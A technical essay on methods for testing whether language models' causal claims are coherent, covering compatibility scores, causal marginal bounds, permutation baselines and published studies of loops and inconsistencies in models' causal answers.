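The claims imply that the effect of income on health explains the whole correlation of 0.5 between them, but also that schooling adds another 0.125. For the correlation to be 0.5, a variable outside the set would have to cancel that 0.125 exactly by pushing income and health in opposite directions.

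If the language model had claimed an effect of 1/3 for income on health and kept its other claims, the joint model would need no confounding. The direct effect of schooling on health would be 1/3, the back-door part would be 1/6, and 1/3 + 1/6 is the observed 0.5. Income and health considered as a pair would leave 1/6 unexplained, so the score would be (1/6)², or about 0.028.

But a higher score doesn't mean a better estimate. A claim that income has no effect on health would score 0.19, and a claim that it damages health by 0.5 would score 0.61. These claims leave a large part of the correlation unexplained in the pair, and schooling then accounts for some of it in the joint model. A tester should therefore not rank lists by score alone, or train a model to maximise the score.

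### Reporting correlations as effects

A model would produce the list in the worked example if it copied the correlation table and called each number an effect. Such a list never scores above zero, regardless of the number of variables or the causal order the model chooses. When every claimed effect equals the correlation, pair confounding is zero for every pair, so the score is zero minus a sum of squares.

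Copying can produce a much worse score than −0.016. In the country data that Jahn and Janzing use, population density has a correlation of 0.708 with average income and 0.078 with happiness, and income has a correlation of 0.745 with happiness. If a model reported these three numbers as effects, in the causal order density, income, happiness, density would raise happiness through income by 0.708 × 0.745, or about 0.527. But the reported total effect is only 0.078, so the direct effect of density on happiness would have to be about −0.449.

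Density would then raise income and directly lower happiness, which would reduce the correlation between income and happiness by about 0.318. Confounding from outside the set would have to add the same amount back. The score is −(0.318)², or about −0.10.

A copied list scores exactly zero only if the joint model leaves no pair confounded. This happens in an unconfounded chain such as smoking → tar → cancer, where the correlation between smoking and cancer is the product of the smoking-tar and tar-cancer correlations. Every correlation in such a chain equals the total effect, so a language model that copied the table would be right.

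The score would usually reveal that a language model had copied the correlations from its prompt, because the joint model would be left with confounding that the pairs don't have. Repeating the questions or searching for loops would not reveal the copying.

### Correct claims score above zero on average

A negative score counts against a list only if correct claims seldom get one. Jahn and Janzing prove a result about averages. Imagine drawing a linear model of three or more variables at random, with normally distributed noise, and writing down its true total effects. The expected score of these correct claims is above zero under three assumptions:

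- **Unbiasedness.** Each direct effect averages zero over the random draws.
- **Independence.** The direct effects are independent of one another and of the variances and covariances of the noise terms.
- **Non-degeneracy.** Every direct effect varies from draw to draw, and no noise term is an exact combination of the others.

For the proof, they split the part of each pair's correlation that its total effect doesn't explain into two. Call the part from common causes inside the set *B*, and the part that involves confounding from outside the set ε. A model of the pair alone leaves both unexplained, while the joint model leaves only ε. The pair therefore contributes this to the score:

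(*B* + ε)² − ε² = *B*² + 2*B*ε

The first term is never negative, and its average is positive for at least one pair. The second term averages zero because every product in it contains a direct effect that appears only once, is independent of the rest, and averages zero. The overall average is therefore positive.

A positive average doesn't guarantee that most correct lists score above zero, so Jahn and Janzing also ran simulations like those for the incompatibility score. This time they used random linear models and added random errors of increasing size to the true total effects. Each point in their results combines 50 models with 20 draws of the errors.

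Most correct lists scored above zero, and the share above zero fell steadily as the errors grew. The number of hidden variables made little difference. The score separated correct lists from incorrect ones better with more observed variables and more arrows between them, because both create more common causes inside the set. In a January 2026 draft, Jahn and Janzing report a slight exception for very sparse models, such as those with ten variables and a 10% chance of each arrow. With so few common causes in the set, the joint and pairwise models have almost the same confounding, so the score is close to zero even for correct claims.

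The simulations are also limited evidence about language models. The random effects were as likely to be negative as positive, much as the theorem assumes. The errors were independent across pairs, whereas a language model might overestimate every effect of income.

### How much data the score needs

In practice, a tester has to estimate the correlations from a sample. Jahn and Janzing prove that the estimated score is within a distance *e* of the true score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent samples is at least

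*C* × *n*⁴ (1 + *a* + *b*)⁴ *V*⁴ / *e*² × log(*n*/δ)

Here *n* is the number of variables, *V* is the largest variance and *C* is a constant. The claims determine *a*, the largest claimed total effect, and *b*, which measures the largest contribution from common causes in the set. Doubling *n* multiplies the bound by more than 16, even if the other quantities stay the same.

This is a worst case, and the simulations needed far less data. Fewer than 100 samples were enough for the estimated score to have the right sign in more than 90% of test cases. Only the sign is needed to decide whether a list violates the postulate. Large errors tend to give scores far from zero, where sampling error seldom changes the sign.

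### When correct claims score below zero

The formula *B*² + 2*B*ε also shows when the postulate fails. A pair contributes a negative amount when its observed and hidden confounding have opposite signs and the observed part is less than twice the size of the hidden part, so the two don't have to come close to cancelling.

Suppose that schooling raises income by 0.5, schooling directly raises health by 0.2, and income raises health by 0.5. Suppose also that some people work very long hours, which raises their income but harms their health, and that this contributes −0.15 to the correlation between income and health. The set of variables does not include working hours.

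Schooling contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the same correlation, so the correlation is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.45. If a language model gets all three total effects exactly right, the pair leaves −0.05 of the correlation between income and health unexplained, while the joint model leaves −0.15. The score is the difference between the squares of these two values, 0.0025 − 0.0225 = −0.02.

A model that copied the correlations (0.5, 0.45 and 0.45) would score about −0.013, which is better than the correct list would score, although both would fail.

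Jahn and Janzing argue that violations by true models require fine-tuning, and in the January draft they say such violations usually involve near-failures of faithfulness. The schooling example has neither fine-tuning nor near-failures. None of its correlations is close to zero, whether or not we hold the third variable fixed. Their argument is more convincing for large models, where many pairs contribute to the score. With three variables, only one pair can have a back-door part, so a single hidden factor that works against it can decide the result.

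The argument depends on mixed signs, even with many variables. In the country data, 20 of the 21 correlations are positive, because richer countries tend to have higher literacy, better sanitation and longer life expectancy. If hidden factors also push these variables in the same direction, *B* and ε will usually both be positive and correct claims will pass easily. If an important hidden factor works against the observed ones for many pairs, correct claims could fail even in a large set.

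A negative score is therefore a reason to examine the claims, but it doesn't prove that any of them is false. A tester can look at which pairs contribute most to the score and ask whether a real factor outside the set could explain the confounding they imply. For income and health, working hours would be a plausible factor. The score doesn't show whether the language model took that factor into account, so the tester has to ask the model.

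### When causal models of individuals conflict

Linear effects describe averages. When the variables are binary and the claims are about individuals, models that each fit their own data can contradict each other. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, study when such models can be parts of one larger model.

Their small example uses abstract variables, which we can treat as a pill, a gene and recovery from a disease. In a trial, half of the patients recover whether or not they take the pill. In a separate study, 60% of patients have the gene, half of all patients recover, and nobody without the gene recovers. No study has recorded both the pill and the gene. We assume that the two are independent and that nothing confounds their effects on recovery.

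Patients can respond to the pill in four ways. Some never recover, some always recover, some recover only with the pill and some recover only without it. In the trial, the pill makes no difference on average, which could be because it affects nobody or because it helps half of the patients and harms the other half. Both possibilities predict the same results in every trial of the pill. They differ only on counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it.

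The gene study shows that the 40% of patients without the gene don't recover with or without the pill, so at least 40% of all patients belong to the type that never recovers. The shares of the other types follow from the 50% recovery rate in both arms of the trial.

| Type of patient | Share allowed by the trial alone | Share allowed by both studies |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0–50% | 40–50% |
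| Always recovers | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| Recovers only with the pill | 0–50% | 0–10% |
| Recovers only without the pill | 0–50% | 0–10% |

The pill can therefore change the outcome for at most 20% of patients. If a language model's estimate were 60%, with equal numbers helped and harmed, it would fit the trial but contradict the gene study. A test that looks only at average effects would not detect the conflict, because the average effect is zero in both cases.

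In general, if a share θ of patients has the gene, at least 1 − θ must be of the type that never recovers. As θ falls towards 50%, the range shrinks to a single point. At 50%, everyone with the gene recovers and nobody else does, so the pill can't affect anyone.

Gresele and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. Two binary causes allow 16 response patterns, each of which specifies the outcome for all four combinations of the causes. When one cause is fixed, each pattern reduces to one of the four types for the other cause. The shares of the 16 patterns must reproduce the shares of the types in both smaller models, which gives a set of linear equations. Linear programming can then find the range of models that fit.

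In 1,000 random examples for each of two settings, combining the two sets of data narrowed the possible models at least 30% of the time, and sometimes ruled out more than half of them. It ruled out more when the causes came closer to determining the outcome. But combining the data can never rule out the model in which a cause changes the outcome for as few individuals as the data on that cause allow, so a speaker who always claims the weakest possible influence on individuals always passes this test.

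*Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem* (2023) uses the same constraints to narrow estimates of quantities such as the probability that a patient who recovered after treatment would not have recovered without it.

### What the stronger test assumes

The method assumes that each patient has a definite outcome both with and without the pill, though nobody can observe both. The statistician Philip Dawid has called models of this kind "metaphysical" because they include claims that no experiment could refute or that researchers don't need. Gresele and colleagues reply that adding a variable can sometimes refute such claims, as the gene study does here.

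A patient's outcome may also be partly random, even given every hidden factor. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers models in which some probabilities remain strictly between zero and one given these factors, which is impossible in a deterministic model. These assumptions lead to their own bounds on counterfactual probabilities, so a tester should check whether the language model treats the outcome as fully determined or partly random before counting a conflict between claims about individuals.

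The calculation also becomes unwieldy as the number of causes grows. Three binary causes allow 256 response patterns, four allow 65,536 and five allow about 4.3 billion. The approach extends to variables with more than two categories and to hidden confounding, but both add unknowns. Continuous variables such as income or life expectancy generally have infinitely many response patterns, so a tester has to divide the values into categories or restrict how the outcome can respond to its causes.

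## When a coherent speaker fails the test and an incoherent one passes

A hidden factor such as working hours can give three correct claims about schooling, income and health a negative compatibility score. Yes-or-no tests also fail some correct answers, and both kinds of test pass some answers that should fail. False alarms mostly occur when assumptions about the questions, the world or the speaker are wrong. A tester should check these assumptions before concluding that the language model's claims are incoherent.

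### One population and one meaning per word

Faller and colleagues assume that a single causal model generated all their data. For a language model, the equivalent assumption is that every answer describes the same population in the same period.

A model's answers can all be correct and still break the chaining rule if they are about different populations. For example, its answers might be that bed nets reduce mosquito bites, that mosquito bites cause malaria, and that bed nets have no effect on malaria. The first claim is true almost everywhere, the second is true in Uganda, and the third is true in Sweden, where mosquitoes bite but don't spread malaria. Mixing populations can also hide a conflict, if the one answer that would have exposed it is about a different place.

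Naming the place and year in every prompt helps, and the tester can also ask the model to restate them with each answer. The population should be fairly narrow. Jahn and Janzing use data on 179 countries from 1950 to 2025, and a claim about how much sanitation lengthens life could be right for one end of that period and wrong for the other.

Words can also change their meaning between questions. "Interest rate" can mean the nominal rate that a bank advertises or the real rate, which adjusts for inflation. A model might say that expected inflation raises interest rates, meaning nominal rates, and that higher interest rates discourage borrowing, meaning real rates. It could then deny that expected inflation discourages borrowing without contradicting itself, because the nominal rate may rise just enough to leave the real rate unchanged. A tester who recorded both rates as "interest rate" would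 wrongly judge these answers incoherent.

The opposite mistake produces a false pass. If one prompt says "tar deposits" and another says "tar in the lungs", software that treats them as two variables will miss any contradiction between the answers. To catch both problems, the tester can ask the model in separate conversations how someone would measure each variable. If it describes different measurements for one variable, or the same measurement for two, the definitions need to be revised.

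### Feedback between variables

Dates in the prompt stop a test from counting the effects of income and health on each other as a loop, but they don't help when the question is where the two settle in the long run.

The method in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* allows such loops if the effects are linear and the product of the effects around a loop isn't exactly 1. Suppose one extra unit of income adds 0.3 units of health, and one extra unit of health adds 0.2 units of income. A windfall of one unit of income adds 0.3 to health, which adds 0.06 to income, which adds 0.018 to health, and so on. Income ends up 1/(1 − 0.06), or about 1.06, units higher. If the product were 1 instead of 0.06, each round would add as much as the one before, and income would keep rising forever.

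Allowing loops weakens the test. The researchers prove that experiments fully determine a model of this kind if, for every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment sets the first and measures the second. A complete list of numerical total effects in both directions contains the same information. The list has exactly as many numbers as the model has direct effects, so it has no extra numbers to check for a contradiction.

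Yes-or-no answers can still conflict when there are loops, because the chaining rule still applies. If income and health affect each other and health affects schooling, then income also affects schooling, unless the effects cancel out. A tester who expects feedback can therefore keep the chaining rule and leave loops out of the score.

### Effects that cancel

The contraceptive pill can cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. If the two effects canceled out in some population, it would be true that the pill prevents pregnancy, that pregnancy causes clots, and that the pill has no effect on the overall risk of clots. The chaining rule would reject these claims because it assumes faithfulness.

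The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation almost never happens, is weaker here because people who say "no effect" rarely mean an effect of exactly zero. Suppose the pill changes the risk by −0.2 through pregnancy, its direct effect is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the speaker says "no" to any overall effect smaller than 0.1 in size. Exact cancellation then has probability zero, but the speaker will say "no" whenever the direct effect is between 0.1 and 0.3, which is 40% of the time.

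A follow-up question about the direct effect can separate this case from a real conflict. For example, the tester can ask whether the pill would raise the risk of clots among women who would not become pregnant anyway. If the answer is yes, the model's claims include an effect that could offset the benefit. If the answer is no, the contradiction remains. The tester can also ask for numbers, since Jahn and Janzing's compatibility score, unlike their yes-or-no test, doesn't require faithfulness.

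### Effects too small to mention

The chaining rule can fail when effects are small, even if no effects cancel each other out. Suppose schooling raises income by 0.4 standard deviations, income raises health by 0.4, and schooling affects health in no other way. Schooling then raises health by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Jahn and Janzing tell models to answer yes if an intervention would "significantly" change the other variable. A speaker who counts only effects of at least 0.2 as significant could say that schooling affects income and income affects health, but that schooling doesn't affect health. These answers are correct by the speaker's own standard, but they fail the test. Effects multiply along a chain, so for the effect across two equal links to reach 0.2, each link has to be at least √0.2, or about 0.45. With three equal links, each has to be at least about 0.58.

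Thresholds for confounding cause the same trouble. Now suppose schooling raises income by 0.5 and directly raises health by 0.5, while income raises health by 0.6. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between income and health is:

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85

The effect of income contributes 0.6 to the correlation between income and health, and confounding by schooling contributes 0.25, or about 29% of the total. A model asked whether most of the correlation is due to confounding should therefore say no. But the confounding rule requires a two-headed arrow between income and health, because schooling affects both. A model that gave three correct effects and three correct answers about confounding would get an incompatibility score of 1. Both calculations are illustrations, not published results.

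Asking about any effect "however small" removes the threshold, but it biases the model towards answering yes to everything. The tester can do better by asking for a rough effect size and applying a cutoff afterwards. The tester can then count a broken chain only when the product of its links is above the cutoff, and check whether the verdict changes with the cutoff.

### Beliefs that the speaker has not put together

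Someone can know that *A* affects *B* and that *B* affects *C* without having considered whether *A* affects *C*. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands?*, tested whether people infer the third claim from the first two. People did so for chains they remember as a single mechanism, such as exercising, becoming thirsty and drinking water. But they tended not to accept that sex causes nausea, even though they saw strong links from sex to pregnancy and from pregnancy to nausea. Two further experiments ruled out the explanation that people had good reasons for treating these chains differently.

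If "cause" means having any effect at all, these answers are incoherent and should fail the test. But it would be wrong to conclude that the participants don't understand pregnancy. Either they have the facts they need but haven't combined them, or they dislike using the word "cause" for such an indirect link.

The tester can check for this in a language model by rewording the question as an intervention, which avoids the word "cause". If the conflict remains, the tester can show the model its answers about the two links and ask the third question again. If the model then corrects itself, it had the information but failed to use it.

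No limited reasoner can work out everything its beliefs imply. Even seven variables form 35 triples, any of which could contain a broken chain. Reporting how many answers each conflict involves is therefore useful, because missing a contradiction among three answers is a worse failure than missing one spread over nine.

### Answers that pass too easily

Some answers pass because nothing else in the list could contradict them. The tester can measure this by switching one answer at a time between yes and no and rerunning the test. Suppose the model's answers are that smoking affects tar, tar affects cancer and smoking affects cancer. Changing the last answer to "no" creates a contradiction. Changing either of the others doesn't, because smoking could affect cancer by a route that bypasses tar. So the test checks only one of the three answers. It can check an even smaller share of the answers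 if the sets of variables overlap very little.

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by giving vague answers. "It may play a role" is consistent with any other answer, and a claim of both an effect and confounding rules out very little. Jahn and Janzing point out that claiming an effect without confounding is more specific, and so easier to refute, than allowing for both. Testers should require definite answers and report how often the model didn't give one.

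A model can also pass by reproducing a diagram from a textbook. The tester can detect this by changing the facts. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the model's answers, the tester can ask about a population whose cigarettes leave no tar. Smoking should then have no effect on cancer, and if the model's answers still include one, the model is probably repeating its training data.

A false theory can be coherent. Many nineteenth-century doctors believed that sewage caused cholera by fouling the air, when it actually did so by contaminating drinking water. A coherence test should therefore include some questions that experiments have already settled.

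Finally, a model may fit its answers to earlier ones in the same conversation, as it could in Jahn and Janzing's tests. To measure this effect, the tester can insert an answer the model never gave, such as "cancer causes smoking", and see whether its later answers change to fit.

### The permutation test

Correct answers can break the rules and poor ones can satisfy them, so a raw score means little without a baseline. Eulig and colleagues' permutation test provides one by shuffling a graph's variable names. A causal graph implies that, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of every other variable it doesn't affect. The test counts how many of these independences fail in the data, both for the original graph and for each shuffled one. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. A low *p*-value is evidence against the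 null hypothesis that the names in the original graph might as well have been assigned at random.

Shuffling the names gives a fairer comparison than drawing new graphs at random. A new graph might imply fewer independences and so have fewer chances to fail. It might also imply independences with fewer variables held fixed, and statistical tests of these tend to give fewer false alarms. A shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, with the same numbers of variables held fixed.

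The graph smoking → tar → cancer implies only that smoking and cancer are independent given tar. There are six ways to assign the three names to the graph's nodes. If the graph is correct and the data show no other independences, the two arrangements with tar in the middle have no failures and the other four have one each. The *p*-value is 2/6, or about 0.33, so even a correct graph of this kind can't get a significant result.

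Eulig and colleagues detect this problem by calculating the share of shuffled graphs that imply the same independences as the original. Here that share is also 2/6. If the share is above the chosen cutoff, such as 5%, they can't use the test to judge the graph. If the share is below the cutoff but the *p*-value is above it, they call the graph falsified. If both are below the cutoff, they call it corroborated, which is weaker than verified.

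They applied the test to three real systems with widely accepted graphs:

| System | Variables | Implied independences that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling molecules in human immune cells | 11 | 8% |
| Car specifications and fuel consumption | 6 | 50% |
| Services in a cloud application | 39 | 22% |

Each independence test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so someone who expected only 5% of the tests to fail would have rejected all three graphs. But all three did significantly better than their shuffled versions. Eleven names can be arranged in about 40 million ways, so the researchers used a random sample of 1,000 arrangements.

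They also simulated experts with partial knowledge. Some knew every link among a subset of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, the test falsified graphs from experts who knew the links among 80% of the variables or fewer. A graph can therefore fail even if its author knows a lot about the subject.

The test is less informative if the data helped to produce the graph. Eulig and colleagues warn that when a discovery algorithm has used some independences to build a graph, only the remaining ones can count as evidence for that graph. The same caution applies to a language model that saw a correlation table in its prompt.

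### Comparing a model with chance

To compare an incompatibility score with chance, the tester has to shuffle the arrows instead of the names. One way is to give each pair of variables the model's complete answer about another pair and choose the direction of any effect at random. This preserves how often an effect and confounding occur together.

This baseline doesn't detect a model that claims every pair of variables is confounded and always names the alphabetically earlier variable as the cause. For seven variables, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of directions contain no loops, so about 0.24% of shuffled lists would match the model's perfect score. The result would look highly significant, although the model had used no knowledge of causes.

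Renaming the variables would expose a model that picks causes by alphabetical order. If the tester replaced "income" with "earnings", the model's output would change from "health affects income" to "earnings affect health".

Numerical claims need a chance baseline too, because random claims scored above zero on average when Jahn and Janzing tested them. They drew the random effects from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance as the language models' answers.

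A three-variable example shows why. Call the claimed effect of schooling on income *a*, of schooling on health *b*, and of income on health *c*. The back-door part is *B* = *a*(*b* − *ac*). If *r* is the correlation between income and health, the score is:

2(*r* − *c*)*B* − *B*²

If *a*, *b* and *c* are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the term containing *r* averages zero, −2*cB* averages 2σ⁴, and *B*² averages σ⁴ + 3σ⁶. The average score is therefore σ⁴ − 3σ⁶ whatever the data look like, or about 0.006 for σ = 0.3. A slightly positive score is not evidence that a model did better than guessing.

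### Comparing a model with a truthful speaker

The tester also needs to know what a speaker who got everything right would score. The tester can find this out by simulating a speaker from a known graph, like the perfect expert in *Causal Order*. When a question about two variables also names some others, this expert says that the first variable affects the second if a directed path runs from the first to the second without passing through any of the other named variables.

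The simulated speaker should use the same thresholds as the prompt. In their simulations of yes-or-no answers, Jahn and Janzing count every effect and all confounding, however weak, but they ask language models to report only significant effects and strong confounding. A tester could instead start from their random linear models, which include effect sizes, and have the simulated speaker say yes to, for example, effects above 0.2 and confounding that accounts for more than half of a correlation.

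Thresholds and link strengths can greatly affect the score. In an invented chain of seven variables, each raises the next by 0.8 standard deviations and nothing else connects them. The weakest effect, from the first variable to the last, is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the speaker says yes to all 21 effects. It also correctly says no to confounding for every pair. Jahn and Janzing's approximation would add 15 two-headed arrows to these answers, giving the speaker a score of 15.

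If each link were 0.4 instead, only the six effects between neighbours would be above the cutoff. The score would be 3, because the smallest change that satisfies the chaining rule is to delete three of the six arrows. Both lists are correct by the speaker's thresholds. A language model using the same thresholds could score below 15 on the stronger chain only by getting something wrong.

Nobody knows the correct graph for a real subject, so the tester has to simulate many plausible ones. If the language model's score is typical of truthful speakers and rare among shuffled lists, its rule violations are no reason to distrust its answers. If truthful speakers and shuffled lists get similar scores, the test can't distinguish knowledge from guessing and needs a better design.

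### Comparing a model with people

Testing human experts shows how well a knowledgeable but limited reasoner can do. They should get the same questions as the model, in the same format. *Causal Order* reports that human annotators, like language models, gave more accurate causal orders when asked about three variables at a time instead of two. The tester should score each expert's answers separately, as with a model's repeated runs.

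People who understand a subject fairly well can still fail the test. One of Tatlidil and colleagues' participants described a kerosene lamp with reasonable accuracy (d′ = 1.77), but linked the wick and the burner in both directions. A test that doesn't allow loops would count this as a contradiction.

Human mistakes can also improve a score. In an experiment reported in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, 82% of participants' errors were links they added that didn't exist, compared with 59% expected by chance. When one variable affected another only through a third, participants correctly left out the direct link 16% of the time. The chaining rule requires that same link from the start of a chain to its end, so if a tester asked these people for direct effects and then scored their answers as total effects, the mistake would make them look more coherent.

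## Studies that have tested language models' causal claims

Most researchers who ask language models about causes remove contradictions to get an accurate graph. Jahn and Janzing scored the contradictions instead. They applied their compatibility score to effect sizes and their incompatibility score to yes-or-no answers, using the same seven variables and the same models for both.

### Effect sizes for seven country indicators

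The variables were population density, literacy, average daily income, access to sanitation, the share of adults who smoke, happiness and life expectancy. Jahn and Janzing expected strong causal paths among some of them, such as from literacy through income to happiness. They included population density because it probably has little direct effect on most of the others but is strongly confounded with income.

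The paper tested ten models from six developers. They included Google's Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion. Another was Anthropic's Claude Opus, but the version is uncertain because the paper lists Claude Opus 4.5 while its appendix credits the best sparse graph to Claude Opus 4.6.

Each run was a single conversation that began with the definitions of the variables and a table of their correlations. The model first put the seven variables in causal order. Then, for each of the 21 pairs, it estimated how many standard deviations the later variable would change if an intervention raised the earlier variable by one standard deviation. The prompt specified total effects and included the instruction not to "assume away confounding". The software repeated a request only when the reply had the wrong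 format.

Jahn and Janzing ran this 15 times per model and averaged the scores. Many models had negative averages, which count against their claims. Random effects scored above zero, so these models did worse than random numbers. More capable models tended to score higher.

Scores below chance suggest a shared fault rather than simple ignorance, and the correlation table is an obvious suspect. A model that copies the table can never score above zero. A model might also discount each correlation a little, knowing that correlation isn't causation. The three-variable formula shows what would happen if it halved every number:

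| Variables, in causal order | Score if the model copies the correlations | Score if it halves them |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, sanitation, life expectancy | −0.003 | 0.058 |
| Density, income, happiness | −0.101 | −0.026 |

These figures follow from the published correlations and are not among Jahn and Janzing's results. They show that a single mechanical rule that uses no causal knowledge can pass on some variables and fail on others. Halved correlations would therefore be a useful second baseline alongside random numbers.

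### Yes-or-no answers about the same countries

In the graph experiment, the models did not put the variables in order first, so their answers could form loops. For each pair, the models had to state whether one variable affected the other, in which direction, and whether there was confounding. The software randomly chose which variable in each pair to name first. Ten runs of each of the ten models produced 100 graphs.

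Only one of the 100 outputs, the complete graph mentioned earlier, was fully compatible. Several others had low scores mainly because they were very dense. Among the graphs with at most two thirds of the possible arrows, the best score was 4, for a Claude Opus graph with 11 one-way and 14 two-headed arrows, about 60% of the possible total.

The thresholds in the prompt make these scores hard to interpret. The standing instructions told the models to answer yes to an effect if an intervention "would significantly change the effect variable", and yes to confounding only if the effect fails to explain "MOST of the correlation". Each question, however, described confounding as "significant correlation not explained by the causal effect", which is a lower threshold. If confounding produces 29% of a correlation, as in the earlier schooling example, a model could reasonably answer no under the instructions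 and yes under the question's wording.

Under the strict standard, even a tiny correlation also counts as mostly unexplained when neither variable affects the other, because none of it comes from an effect. Smoking and income have a correlation of only 0.019 in the data, but a model that reports no effect between them still has reason to report confounding. The best sparse graph has ten pairs without an effect, so the standard alone could account for many of its 14 two-headed arrows.

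Every model except Gemma 3 27B broke the confounding rule. Gemma claimed confounding between all or almost all pairs in every run, which kept it from breaking the rule. The thresholds can make correct answers break this rule, so Claude Opus's score of 4 doesn't mean it made four false claims. Jahn and Janzing also don't describe a random baseline for the graph scores.

Another limitation is the shared conversation, because the same model might do worse across separate conversations. All the runs also used one wording, so they don't measure how much the results vary with rewording.

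### Loops in answers about pairs

In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha and colleagues counted the loops in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's causal claims about the variables in eight published graphs, mostly about health. They asked the model about each pair of variables separately, then tried a longer prompt that named all the variables, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Finally, they asked about every set of three variables.

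| Graph | Loops, simple pair prompt | Loops, longer pair prompt | Loops, triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer | 0 | no result | 0 |
| Asia, shortened | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's | 684 | 0 | 0 |
| Covid-19 | over 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Child | over 3,000 | over 500 | 0 |
| Neuropathic pain | over 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

GPT-4, a stronger model, still produced loops. With the simple pair prompt, it produced none on the Asia graph and one on the Alzheimer's graph, but over 10,000 on the Child graph, which has 20 variables. The researchers also tried showing the model the directions it had already chosen, but report that variations of this kind still often led to loops.

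These large counts exaggerate the number of mistakes, though. Suppose a model puts 20 variables in the correct order and draws an arrow from each to every later one, but reverses the arrow between the first and the last. Any one or more of the 18 variables in between then complete a loop, so this single error creates 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 loops. GPT-4's graph for Child had more loops than GPT-3.5's but was closer to the true graph, with 148 wrong or missing arrows compared with 177 for GPT-3.5.

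The triplet method has several steps:

1. Ask for a graph over each set of three variables, with an instruction to avoid loops.
2. For each pair, take a majority vote among all the triplets that contain it.
3. Send tied votes to a stronger judge, which was GPT-4 for the language models.
4. If the combined graph still has loops, delete arrows on which the votes were divided.

The zeros in the table don't show that GPT-3.5's answers were coherent, because the last step removes loops regardless of the model's answers. A graph may also have no loops because it has few arrows. In the neuropathic pain graph, 13 of the 22 variables had no arrows. A coherence test would have to score the triplet answers before the vote.

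People's answers also contained loops. Fifteen annotators with undergraduate training in science or engineering, but no formal training in causality, answered the same kinds of question about the four smaller graphs. Their answers about pairs of variables averaged 0.67 loops on the Survey graph, compared with 0 for GPT-3.5, and 3 on the shortened Asia graph, compared with 7 for GPT-3.5. Their answers about triplets had no loops, although the researchers settled tied votes by looking up the true graph.

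### Why a causal order is more stable

The Cancer graph shows how much the extra arrows described earlier can distort a comparison. In the true graph, pollution and smoking each cause cancer, which causes shortness of breath and a positive X-ray. A perfect expert's pair answers would add four more arrows to the true graph's four.

For this graph, the human annotators' pair answers differed from the true graph by an average of 4.33 arrows, close to what perfect knowledge would give. Their causal order had no errors, so counting only the wrong arrows would have underestimated what they knew.

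The order is more stable because pollution comes before shortness of breath whether it acts through cancer, by a separate route, or both. For the same reason, an order can't reveal a conflict over routes.

### Causal orders from inconsistent answers

Variables can't be put in a causal order when the claimed directions between them form a loop. In *Discovery of Maximally Consistent Causal Orders with Large Language Models*, Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2024) proposed finding every order that agrees as much as possible with the model's answers. They ask the model the same yes-or-no question in several wordings and record the share of yeses. They ask about each direction separately, so a model can answer yes to both.

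*Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (July 2025 version) includes an example with four variables. For each pair, a table gives the share of yes answers to the question asked in each direction.

| Pair | Yes, the first causes the second | Yes, the second causes the first |
|---|---|---|
| *W* and *X* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *W* and *Y* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *W* and *Z* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
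| *X* and *Y* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *X* and *Z* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Y* and *Z* | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the more popular direction for each pair gives two loops, *W* → *Y* → *Z* → *W* and *X* → *Y* → *Z* → *X*. Both loops include the arrow from *Y* to *Z*, so reversing it removes both. This lowers agreement by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while the next best repair lowers it by 0.9. *W* and *X* are tied, so there are two best orders: *Z*, *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, *X*, *W*, *Y*.

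Both orders put *Z* before *Y*, although the model said that *Y* causes *Z* in 70% of its answers and the reverse in only 10%. The method gives the best compromise between all the answers, so its result can contradict an answer that the model gave fairly consistently.

Baldo and colleagues tested this method on 11 published graphs with 3 to 8 variables, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. For seven of the graphs, every order the method returned was correct. On the hardest graph, about supermarkets and body weight, the method put three causes after their effects. The researchers' own version of triplet prompting made ten such errors on that graph but did better than the method on two others.

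The answers' failures to fix an order before the repair are more relevant to coherence. The researchers chose one cause in each graph and tried to estimate its effect without breaking ties or loops. They could not do so for 6 of the 11 graphs, which means that the chosen cause in each of the six was in a tie or a loop. Only a loop is a contradiction, and the published results don't separate loops from ties.

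In the earlier version of their work, Baldo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 14 graphs with up to 25 variables. They found that triplet prompting often produced loops, whereas *Causal Order* reported none. They had found no public code for the method and implemented it from the description, so differences between the two implementations may explain the conflicting results.

### Wording and the order of the options

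Some contradictions may come from the format of the question, since there is evidence that language models tend to choose the first option in a multiple-choice question when they don't know the answer. To counter this, Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constraint-Based Discovery with Robust Propagation and Reliable LLM Priors*, ask about each arrow repeatedly, listing the two directions in both orders. They keep an answer only if it wins the majority in both orders.

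This bias could have affected Jahn and Janzing's graph scores. Their answer format always lists "A to B" before "B to A", while the software randomly decides which variable is A. A model that picked the first option whenever it was unsure would give random directions, and random directions among seven variables almost always contain a loop. The incompatibility score would count that loop the same as one formed by confident answers. Asking each question in both orders would distinguish the two kinds of loop.

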